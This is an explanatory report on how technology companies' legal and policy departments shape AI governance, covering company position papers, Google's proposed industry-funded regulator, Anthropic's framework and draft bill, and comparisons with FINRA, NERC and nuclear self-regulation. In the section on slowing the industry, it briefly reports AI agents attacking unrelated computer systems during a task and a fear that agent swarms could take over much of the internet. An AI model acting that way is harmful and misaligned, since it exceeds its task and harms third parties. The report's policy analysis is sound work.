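# How Technology Companies' Legal and Policy Departments Take Part in International AI Governance

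## What company legal and policy departments do and where AI safety rules are made

AI governance consists of the rules that governments, companies and standards bodies apply to the development and use of artificial intelligence, and the arrangements for checking that developers follow them. Much of it concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, most of them American, build such models, but the rules come from US state legislatures, European Union institutions, committees of engineers, international summits and the companies themselves. Company employees take part in all of these. They draft, comment, negotiate and sign, and later respond to the regulators who enforce the rules.

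### Who does what inside a company

In-house lawyers work out what the law requires of a product, what the company would be liable for if the product caused harm, and what its contracts with customers and suppliers should contain. They also review public promises before the company makes them, since those promises can be used against it in a lawsuit. These teams can be small. The law firm WilmerHale's *Redefining the In-House Role in the AI Era* (2026), an interview with Aparna Sridhar, a deputy general counsel at the AI developer Anthropic, puts her team at roughly a dozen lawyers. Two years earlier, the whole company had only a handful of lawyers.

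Policy staff deal with governments, standards bodies and the public on the company's behalf, often under the title "global affairs" or "external affairs". OpenAI's job advertisement *Head of U.S. State Policy and Partnerships* (2026) gives a fair picture of the work. The company wanted someone to build relationships with governors, legislators and mayors, shape legislation, advise executives on political risk and run campaigns, including for its data centres. The new head would work with research, legal and finance teams to align policy with "technical roadmaps and business objectives". OpenAI asked for at least 15 years in state government, technology policy or a related field and a strong grasp of AI issues. It did not ask for experience building or testing models, because policy staff rely on colleagues for that expertise.

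Some of those colleagues are standards engineers, who negotiate technical standards. These are documents, agreed in a standards body, that describe how to meet a requirement. Many standards engineers do this alongside an ordinary engineering job. Other colleagues belong to the safety team, which tests what a model can do and may be called "responsible AI" or the "red team". At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team tests the limits of the models' capabilities.

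When people at a company discover that a model is dangerous, someone else often tells the government. The finding may first pass through lawyers, who worry about liability and confidentiality, and then through policy staff, who worry about how a minister will react. Both have legitimate reasons to edit it, such as removing the details of a working cyberattack, but outsiders see only the final version.

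### Reporting lines

At Google, one executive heads both law and policy. Kent Walker is president of global affairs at Google and its parent, Alphabet. He is also Alphabet's chief legal officer and company secretary, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Legal Chief's Pay Package Dipped to $29 Million in 2025* (2026). His pay of $30.2 million in 2024, the highest of any lawyer in the S&P 500, suggests how senior the job is. His teams handle legal matters, government affairs, content policy and "responsible innovation", according to a biography, Evidence Action's *Kent Walker*. He also oversaw the creation of Google's internal rules for AI, the AI Principles, in 2018 and then chaired its Advanced Technology Review Council, according to another biography, TechNet's *Kent Walker*.

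Microsoft has a similar arrangement on a larger scale. Its law department is part of Corporate, External, and Legal Affairs (CELA), overseen by Brad Smith, the company's vice chair and president and former legal chief. In a memo to the department, Smith (2021) announced its biggest reorganisation in 20 years. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Taps New Legal Chief in Latest C-suite Reshuffle* (2025) reported that Jonathan Palmer had become chief legal officer and that Lisa Monaco, a former US deputy attorney general, had joined to lead global policy. *Internal memos* (Bishop, 2026) reported that Microsoft was moving communications from marketing to Smith, who also oversees the company's lawyers and lobbyists.

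Meta has kept law and policy separate, though this may soon change. C.J. Mahoney, a former Microsoft lawyer and US trade official, became chief legal officer in January 2026 and reports directly to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Reuters' *Meta names Microsoft's Mahoney as chief legal officer* (2026). Joel Kaplan, the chief global affairs officer, runs policy, but *Joel Kaplan leaving Meta after 15 years as policy chief* (Allen, 2026) reported his departure in October. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Joel Kaplan Plans 2027 Exit as Powell McCormick Adds External Affairs* (2026), Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president and vice chairman, takes on external affairs, and Mahoney will probably take on policy duties. In November, Meta's *Media Gallery* still listed Kaplan as chief global affairs officer.

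Anthropic has a legal department, a policy department and a separate Anthropic Institute. Brian Israel is chief legal officer. Elena Leichty became general counsel when Jeffrey Bleich left the post to become an international special envoy, according to *Anthropic names new general counsel as current GC steps into policy role* (Legal Business). Policy has had its own chief since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became the first chief global affairs officer. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). In March 2026, Anthropic placed its Frontier Red Team in the new Institute, which is led by co-founder Jack Clark and also includes teams studying AI's effects on society and the economy.

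Chris Lehane, a veteran political consultant, is OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a critical watchdog page, also gives him this title. Ann O'Leary, once chief of staff to California's governor, joined in January 2026 as vice president of global policy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). An older report, Maginative's *OpenAI Expands Leadership Team with High-Profile Former Government Officials*, names Che Chang as general counsel.

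A company's reporting lines affect who settles disagreements between its lawyers and its policy staff. Lawyers tend to want the company to promise little, while policy staff often want something to offer a government. If both report to the same executive, that executive can settle the matter; otherwise it has to go to the president or chief executive. But an organisation chart does not show whether a safety team can hold back a release or publish a finding that the policy staff would prefer to keep quiet, so an outsider would do well to ask about those powers first.

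### The kinds of rule

Three terms describe who checks that companies follow AI safety rules. In self-governance, a company writes, applies and checks its own rules. In co-regulation, industry writes the detailed rules or checks compliance with them, and a public authority supervises. In public oversight, a public authority checks compliance and can demand information and impose penalties.

Self-governance can be elaborate. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its planned share offering, also describes a trust whose financially disinterested members can elect a majority of the board. But Delaware allows only stockholders with a large enough holding to sue over the balancing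 duty, so members of the public whom the company harms cannot enforce it.

The rules themselves come in six kinds, here roughly in order of legal force.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | How a company gets in | What happens on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company framework | The company's safety, legal and policy staff | It is the author | Criticism; possible claims from misled investors or customers; a fine if a statute backs the framework |
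| Voluntary commitment | Governments and companies together | A government invites it to sign | No legal penalty of its own |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body | Its engineers join, often through a national body | Loss of a certificate; possible contract claims |
| Code of practice | In the EU, independent experts, with comments from companies and others | It comments on drafts, then chooses whether to sign | Regulators can enforce the law behind the code |
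| Statute | Legislators | Lobbying, testimony, consultations | Fines and orders |
| Treaty | States | Through its government, or as an observer | States answer to one another; companies answer only under national law |

Suppose a company decides to test, before releasing a model, whether it can break into computer networks. The requirement first appears in the company's safety framework, a published document in which it states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The safety team proposes testing the model on forty simulated networks. If the model takes over more than ten without help, the company will wait for better safeguards before releasing it. A lawyer changes "will wait" to "expects to wait", and the company can still rewrite the whole framework the following month.

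Its policy staff then take the idea to a summit, where a dozen competitors all have different tests. They can all sign a voluntary commitment to test for serious cyber risks and publish thresholds, but it leaves out the forty networks. These return in some form when an engineer brings the test to a standards committee, which has to decide how many attempts the model gets, which tools it may use and what counts as help. The resulting standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, although EU law presumes that a product meeting certain standards complies.

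The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks) has a safety and security chapter for the most advanced ones. *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (Jackson, 2025) explains that signing the code is voluntary but gives a company an easy way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign but must still obey the Act, which requires risk assessments and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) for models that pose systemic risks. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

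Legislators rarely write details like the forty networks into a statute, though they could. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and penalises them for failing to follow it. Our imaginary requirement would therefore still sit in the developer's own framework, but breaking it could now cost up to $1 million per violation. The law counts a developer as large only if its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, so even the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

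A treaty can extend a requirement to more countries without making it stricter. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that join it but gives each some choice in how it deals with private companies.

Rules gain legal force along this route, but most of the detail remains in the standards, codes and frameworks that statutes and treaties refer to. Company staff write or help to write these documents, so an engineer's afternoon in a committee may do more to determine what a law means in practice than an executive's testimony before the legislature that passed it.

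Governments can also bypass this sequence entirely. Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic responded by disabling access to them. The article also reports that the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company opposed the use of its technology for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. That dispute is before a federal court. The government's actions unsettled other companies too. After the export restrictions, Microsoft president Brad Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, *Brad Smith*, 2026). By October he wanted more regulation and called for global rules with an emergency brake and incident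 reports (Revell, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*, 2026). The two positions are compatible because a large company can plan for a strict rule more easily than for an unpredictable order.

### Who knows and who pays

Regulators need company staff because whoever trains a model sees what it can do before anyone else. Anthropic wrote that its institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess" and promised to report candidly on it. The promise may well be sincere, but the company chooses what to publish, and readers can't know what it left out.

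The same companies face testing, delays and fines under the rules. When Kaplan announced that Meta would not sign the EU code, he objected that it created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act and would throttle the development of frontier models in Europe. He was well placed to know what compliance would involve, but his company would also have to pay for it. Outsiders cannot tell from the statement alone how far his objections reflected expertise and how far they reflected Meta's interests.

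Google has proposed a form of co-regulation. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) outlined an independent body, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, that would set safety standards for frontier models and verify "independent, voluntary audits". He based the proposal on American bodies such as FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under federal supervision, and the organisation that sets reliability rules for the electricity grid. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast interview (Frazier and Walker, 2026), he argued that industry money would let the body hire computer scientists at market salaries, and that it could revise its tests every few months, while a statute might stand unchanged for years. He said the body would complement testing by government laboratories, not replace it.

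His interviewer, Kevin Frazier, raised the suspicion that large companies were building a "regulatory moat", a set of rules that keeps smaller rivals out. He also pointed out that FINRA has lost independence as its federal supervisor tightened control, so a nimble private body might end up as another slow agency. Walker accepted that these were the right questions and said the design of the board and its incentives should draw on the experience of earlier bodies. His answer leaves much unresolved. Higher salaries would help with the shortage of expertise, but the companies being examined would still pay the examiner. If the audits remain voluntary, a company with something to hide can decline one, which makes the proposal closer to self-governance than the comparison with FINRA suggests.

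People also carry knowledge between companies and governments. Cuéllar co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a bill Anthropic endorsed. In January 2026 he joined the trust that is supposed to keep Anthropic to its public purpose, and in August he left it to run the company's policy work. Clark, an Anthropic executive, sits on a commission of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, according to ITU's *Commissioner — Jack Clark*. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) credits OpenAI with influencing the AI transparency laws of both California and New York. Governments would find it hard to write competent rules without such people, and their involvement doesn't prove regulatory capture, in which an industry turns rules to its own benefit against the public interest. But it does mean that much of what officials know about frontier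 models comes through someone whom a developer pays or may later hire. Officials can also learn from whistleblowers, whom SB 53 protects, as Dastin notes. An employee who thinks the official account leaves out a danger therefore has some legal protection for reporting it.

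## Deciding which rules a company will support

A company's executives, lawyers and policy staff have to agree on what it wants before its lobbyists can ask a legislator for anything. Large AI developers usually publish the result as a position paper. According to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a framework for federal rules in June 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, added his own proposal in July. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down.

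A company writing a position paper has to decide who should regulate, whether anyone should be able to block a model's release, who should audit the developer and who should see the report, whether national law should override state law, and what other countries should do. These choices depend on one another. A company can more easily accept a regulator with many duties if that regulator cannot block a release, and thorough audits if nobody outside the company reads the reports.

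### Where the companies differ

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public statements of five developers. The entries below for OpenAI and Meta are based on that comparison, and those for Anthropic and Google on the companies' own papers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or regulates | A government agency, relying on independent evaluators | CAISI, the existing federal testing centre, with a larger role | An industry-funded body under a federal agency | Developers work directly with the government during training |
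| Power to block a release | Yes, on listed grounds | Not addressed | None stated; the developer certifies its own compliance | Opposes review before release |
| Outside audits | Evaluators publish their reviews | State laws should require independent audits | Yearly audits, with confidential reports | Not mentioned |

Meta's position differs most from those of the other companies. In his essay *The Future Is for Everyone*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed that companies give the government models that are still being trained, along with staff to help examine them. He argued that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed "even by a month". Officials might spot a danger earlier this way than in a test just before release. But a partly trained model may lack abilities that it gains later, and officials without the power to hold it back would have to persuade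 the company to act on any danger they found.

OpenAI's silence on blocking releases matters for a similar reason. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a framework that makes testing by CAISI compulsory but gives CAISI no power to stop a release. Developers could also release a model if CAISI missed its testing deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

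Microsoft's main statement is older: a 2023 paper, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which Pielemeier and colleagues still relied on in November 2026. The paper proposed a new regulator that would license both powerful models and the data centres that train them. It also proposed "safety brakes" that would let operators of critical infrastructure disconnect a misbehaving system. Licensing is a stronger control than anything Google or OpenAI now proposes. But Microsoft wrote the paper three years before the government's sudden export order against Anthropic, which Microsoft's president criticised, and the company may no longer support everything in it.

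The companies also disagree about preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI's Chris Lehane has proposed "reverse federalism," in which states first pass similar laws that lead to a national standard. Every state would require a public safety framework, incident reports and independent audits. The federal government would handle national security and highly technical reviews, while states would lead on child safety, energy and education. Matching state laws would give companies much of the uniformity of preemption without having to wait for Congress. The risk for the public is that other states copy a weak early law.

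Google wants the federal government to lead on national security but takes no explicit position on preempting state laws. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) opposed preemption unless Congress first enacts rules at least as strong as the strongest ones the company proposes. Even then, Anthropic wrote, federal law should displace only state rules on the same narrow functions, and complying with federal law should not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

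Anthropic makes the most ambitious international requests. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and adopt compatible safety rules. Other countries could join once they met the coalition's standards. Zuckerberg's essay deals only with cooperation between American developers and the US government.

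### Google's industry-funded regulator

Google's white paper *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) describes the co-regulation scheme that Kent Walker outlined. Google calls the new body a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, and its staff could hold security clearances. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, but Google does not say how many of each. A federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise it. Google models FARO on bodies whose supervising agency has an "ultimate veto". A veto over rules would let the agency reject a weak standard but would not by itself let the agency stop a dangerous model.

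A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggests 10^26 training operations as a first test of whether a model counts. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and the total is a rough measure of how much computing went into a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach 10^26.

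Google regards this count as a placeholder because it can catch a large but harmless model and miss a small, dangerous one. Google wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology or FARO to promptly replace the count with a test of whether a model can meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's rules would start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of Google's figure, but would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each chip, the 116-day training run above would cost about $56 million. A start-up could raise that sum and become a member of FARO while remaining outside Anthropic's rules. Anthropic's scheme would burden small rivals less, but it could also miss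 a dangerous model built by one of them.

Each member would publish a safety framework with levels of risk, the safeguards required at each level, security measures for the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and a plan for serious incidents. Before releasing a "materially new" model, the company would attest, or formally state, to FARO that it had followed this framework and applied appropriate testing standards. Google writes elsewhere in the paper that FARO would "verify" safety practices before launch, which suggests a more active check. But Google proposes neither a waiting period in which FARO could object nor a penalty for a false attestation. Lawmakers would have to add both for verification to mean much.

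Auditors would then visit once a year. At first they would carry out procedural audits, which check whether a developer has kept to its own framework. If that framework contained the test on forty simulated networks, an auditor could check that the company ran it on all forty and delayed release if the model took over more than ten. Later, substantive audits would apply common standards, once FARO had adopted them, and would consider whether ten was a sensible limit. Google proposes that developers "could" hire procedural auditors and, in the longer term, "could be required" to undergo substantive audits, wording that commits companies to little.

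Three protections would limit what an audit reveals. Auditors would work from predefined sets of documents, to reduce the risk of leaking trade secrets. The company could respond to the findings and present a plan of correction before the auditor completed the report. The report would then go to FARO in confidence. The chance to correct mistakes gives a company a good reason to fix them quickly, and some findings, such as a flaw in a developer's security, should stay secret. But the public would never learn that a company had broken its own rules, and FARO might not either, if the final report described only the situation after the correction. Keeping the original finding in the report and publishing a summary would be a simple remedy.

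Google also hopes that other governments will automatically accept models that FARO has verified. Developers would then avoid repeating the same tests in dozens of countries, and governments without their own AI experts would get some assurance. In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, Gondwe (2026) points out that those governments would also inherit American priorities. FARO would concentrate on cyberattacks and weapons, while an African or Latin American regulator might worry more about failures in local languages or dependence on foreign cloud services.

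### Anthropic's agency and its draft bill

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model for regulation. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and argued that the government should therefore be able to block or reverse a release. Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency laws, because nobody knew exactly which risks would appear and an early statute might have targeted the wrong ones. Amodei reported that the company had seen this problem in its own voluntary rules, where minor requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort.

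The framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could worsen the other three. Developers would test for these risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and question its staff. The evaluator would publish its own review, including any disagreement about the level of risk and any doubts about the company's redactions. To stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

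A government agency could act if a developer had not completed the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a stake in the result, or had too little time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic suggests several possible limits on this power, such as requiring the agency to go through a court or to act only on these listed violations rather than its own view of the risk. Restricting the agency to the listed violations would make arbitrary decisions harder, but it would also prevent the agency from acting on a danger that its own staff had seen and every evaluator had missed.

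The example of the forty networks shows how far the two schemes differ. If a model took control of twelve of them and the developer released it anyway, a FARO auditor would find, perhaps months later, that the developer had broken a rule, and would report this in confidence. If the developer had set its limit at thirty, the same auditor would find nothing wrong. In both cases, Anthropic's evaluator could call the risk unacceptable and publish that opinion, giving the agency grounds to intervene.

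Anthropic weakened several of these protections when it turned the framework into a bill. In October, Politico published a draft that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the government could block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains that this would be hard because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The draft required the court to weigh the harm that an order would cause to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available.

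Evaluators could also certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or decide what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft overrode state laws on frontier AI and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July, though he thought it better on security and automated AI research.

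Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that lawmakers had asked to see the company's ideas in legislative form and that the draft did not contain everything it wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply and disputes it point by point. Cimino promised to revise the preemption language so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He wrote that the damage threshold came from California law and probably needed another look. He defended a meaningful court test for blocking but accepted that too demanding a test would make the power useless.

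Mowshowitz answered that some AI accidents would be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards. He added that the evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. Anthropic had its own reason to fear a power to block models quickly, because of the June export order, which the Institute for Law and AI describes as a de facto licensing regime. A company can sincerely want a regulator and also want protection from it, but the draft gave far more weight to the protection. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company would rewrite part of the draft. The affair also shows why outsiders should ask for the legislative text that a company gives lawmakers and compare it with the published paper.

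### Slowing the whole industry

In September, a month before the draft leaked, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went beyond rules for individual models and argued that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

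He proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check training as well as finished models, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and a White House accord later recommended similar steps for the industry. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government help to avoid legal trouble. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, which would be possible only if compliance could be verified.

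The argument depends on what developers would do with the extra time. Amodei thought that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. Someone who accepts this may still doubt that rivals would slow down too. The embedded evaluators matter most in addressing that doubt, because a developer has little reason to slow down if it cannot see whether its competitors are slowing down as well.

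Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unregulated race for customers and investors was dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei (2026) addressed part of this objection in his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed legislation to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier as a whole. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter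 *AI*. Democrats are due to take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so the company may soon have to put its principles into another bill.

### Self-regulation in other industries

Officials in Washington soon took an interest in Google's comparison with stockbrokers. Hassabis published his plan for a similar body on 14 July, and three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing another such plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Hassabis wanted independent technical experts on the board, Claims Journal reports in *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), whereas Google's paper also gives seats to industry.

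Under the White House plan, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the brokers' regulator, FINRA, would also supervise the AI body. The power grid has a similar arrangement. In 2005 Congress provided for an industry body to write and enforce reliability standards under the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) for the role. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) leaves out this example when it describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. Neither arrangement was designed for AI developers, so a FARO with binding powers would probably need a new statute.

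Both bodies have much stronger powers than Google's paper gives FARO. A stockbroker who wants to deal with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel its members. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules. Even so, the model has failed before. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, had not properly policed Nasdaq dealers who were coordinating price quotes at investors' expense. The dealers had gained too much influence over the association, which then had to give outsiders more weight on its board and separate its regulatory work from running the market.

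NERC's history is even more relevant, because its standards were voluntary for decades. In August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Official investigators found that companies had violated NERC's standards, and recommended making the standards compulsory, with penalties for violations. Congress did so in 2005. NERC's trustees are independent of the electricity companies, unlike the mixed board that Google proposes.

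Some of Google's other examples are even weaker. The American Medical Association is a voluntary professional association, while state boards license doctors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 because the accounting profession had failed to regulate itself before the energy company Enron collapsed.

The number of members also matters. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can withstand losing the support of any one of them. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If they shared the cost equally, each would supply about a fifth of FARO's budget. FARO's staff would also know that most of the other jobs in their specialty were at those same companies. A compulsory levy, set by law and collected by the government, would make it harder for a member to threaten to withhold funding.

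A well-known warning about self-regulation comes from the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside inspections or serious penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, used federal data on toxic emissions to compare members with other chemical companies before and after the programme began. Companies with worse pollution were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, since poor performers can benefit from the group's reputation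 without doing what its codes require. Because companies chose whether to join, the comparison cannot show that membership itself slowed their improvement, but it also gives no support to the idea that a published code is enough.

The American nuclear power industry is an encouraging case of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of experienced operators inspect each plant, and INPO gives it a confidential grade. Other utilities' chief executives learn the grade, and it affects the plant's insurance costs. Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited the institute with much of the industry's improvement. Every utility knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply in the 1980s, but the federal regulator was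 tightening its own rules at the same time, so INPO's contribution is hard to measure.

INPO's confidential reports resemble those Google wants for FARO, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs INPO with its own plant inspectors and the power to shut down a reactor. Utilities also served separate regions and seldom competed for customers, so they could share embarrassing lessons with little risk of losing business. Amodei urges AI developers to take a similar attitude, each acting as if the OpenAI incident had been its own. But they compete fiercely, and sharing an embarrassing lesson may help a rival win a contract.

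### Critics and commercial interests

Smaller developers also object that the largest companies are writing rules for everyone. Pielemeier and colleagues list the Canadian developer Cohere among the competitors pushing back, in a post about who gets to define the rules for AI. Part of the problem is cost. A $5 million audit takes a thousandth of the revenue of a company earning $5 billion, but a tenth of the revenue of one earning $50 million. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds largely address this problem, while FARO, as Google describes it, has no exemption for small companies. But an exemption does not give a small company a say in standards that its customers may later demand.

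Civil society groups worry more about who controls the checks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government must do the first checks because a market of independent private assessors does not yet exist. Officials could hand over the work as that market develops, but should always be able to act when private checks fail. Gondwe wants FARO to have a board whose majority represents the public interest, independently managed funding required by law, public summaries of audits, and limits on staff moving between the regulator and the companies. Google's paper proposes that FARO weigh safety against "speed to market in a global race". Gondwe fears that this could make a company's release schedule a matter of national interest, so that a cautious regulator would appear to threaten it.

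Google answers such worries by pointing to the speed and expertise that Walker claimed for the new body. Gondwe accepts that Google has expertise and that its plan addresses real weaknesses. His conditions fit most of the plan, so a company that rejected them would reveal something about what it wanted from FARO.

Each company's position suits its business. Google sells many kinds of AI products, and its plan would limit the new regulator to the most powerful models and leave chatbots and workplace software mostly to existing law. Reciprocity would also make those models cheaper to sell abroad. Anthropic, which markets itself on safety, already does much of the testing it wants to require, and slower AI development would help preserve its lead. Its proposed limits on chip exports would hold back Chinese rivals. OpenAI would gain more uniform state laws before Congress acts, and Meta would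 avoid delays to its releases.

These interests are a reason to check the companies' arguments but not to dismiss them. Each company recommends a policy that suits it, and the policies are incompatible, so we cannot use commercial interest to determine which is right. It is more useful to look for disinterested people who reach the same conclusion as a company. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, shares Anthropic's view that preemption should be narrow and depend on a strong federal framework. It also helps to ask how a proposal would disadvantage the company making it. Anthropic's June framework would let the government keep Anthropic's own models off the market and would leave the company open to lawsuits, which is some evidence that the company meant what it wrote. The October draft would have considerably reduced the first of these disadvantages.

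## Working in technical standards committees

The companies' position papers leave many details to technical standards, and California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Committees of engineers write these standards, often over several years.

Two committees matter most for AI. SC 42 (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42) belongs to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and its members are national standards bodies from around the world. JTC 21 belongs to CEN and CENELEC, two European organisations also made up of national bodies. Among other things, JTC 21 develops harmonised standards at the European Commission's request. Anyone who follows these standards is presumed to comply with EU law, a status known as presumption of conformity.

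The European Commission has requested standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, for what the AI Act calls high-risk systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The standards do not cover frontier models as such, for which the EU relies on its code of practice. A developer who wanted to standardise the test on forty simulated networks would therefore take it to SC 42 or an American body.

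The two committees' work overlaps. Under an agreement between CEN and ISO, a European committee can adopt an international standard in full, and the Commission prefers this where the standard fits EU law. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. A company that wants to influence a European standard therefore has good reason to start years earlier, in SC 42.

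### How a company gets a seat

A company takes part in either committee through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, because it cannot join directly. It joins the national body, pays a membership fee and asks for a place on the "mirror committee" that follows the work. The national body can then send the company's engineer to a working group that drafts the standards. Engineers in a working group speak for themselves and their employers. At JTC 21's plenary meetings, national delegations present the positions their mirror committees have agreed.

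A multinational can do this in every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that she had seen one company's expert defend a comment by a colleague from another country. Another expert described people from seven countries who voiced similar opinions and turned out to "all have the same line manager". Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. The head of a delegation must present the national position faithfully, but can do a lot to shape it beforehand.

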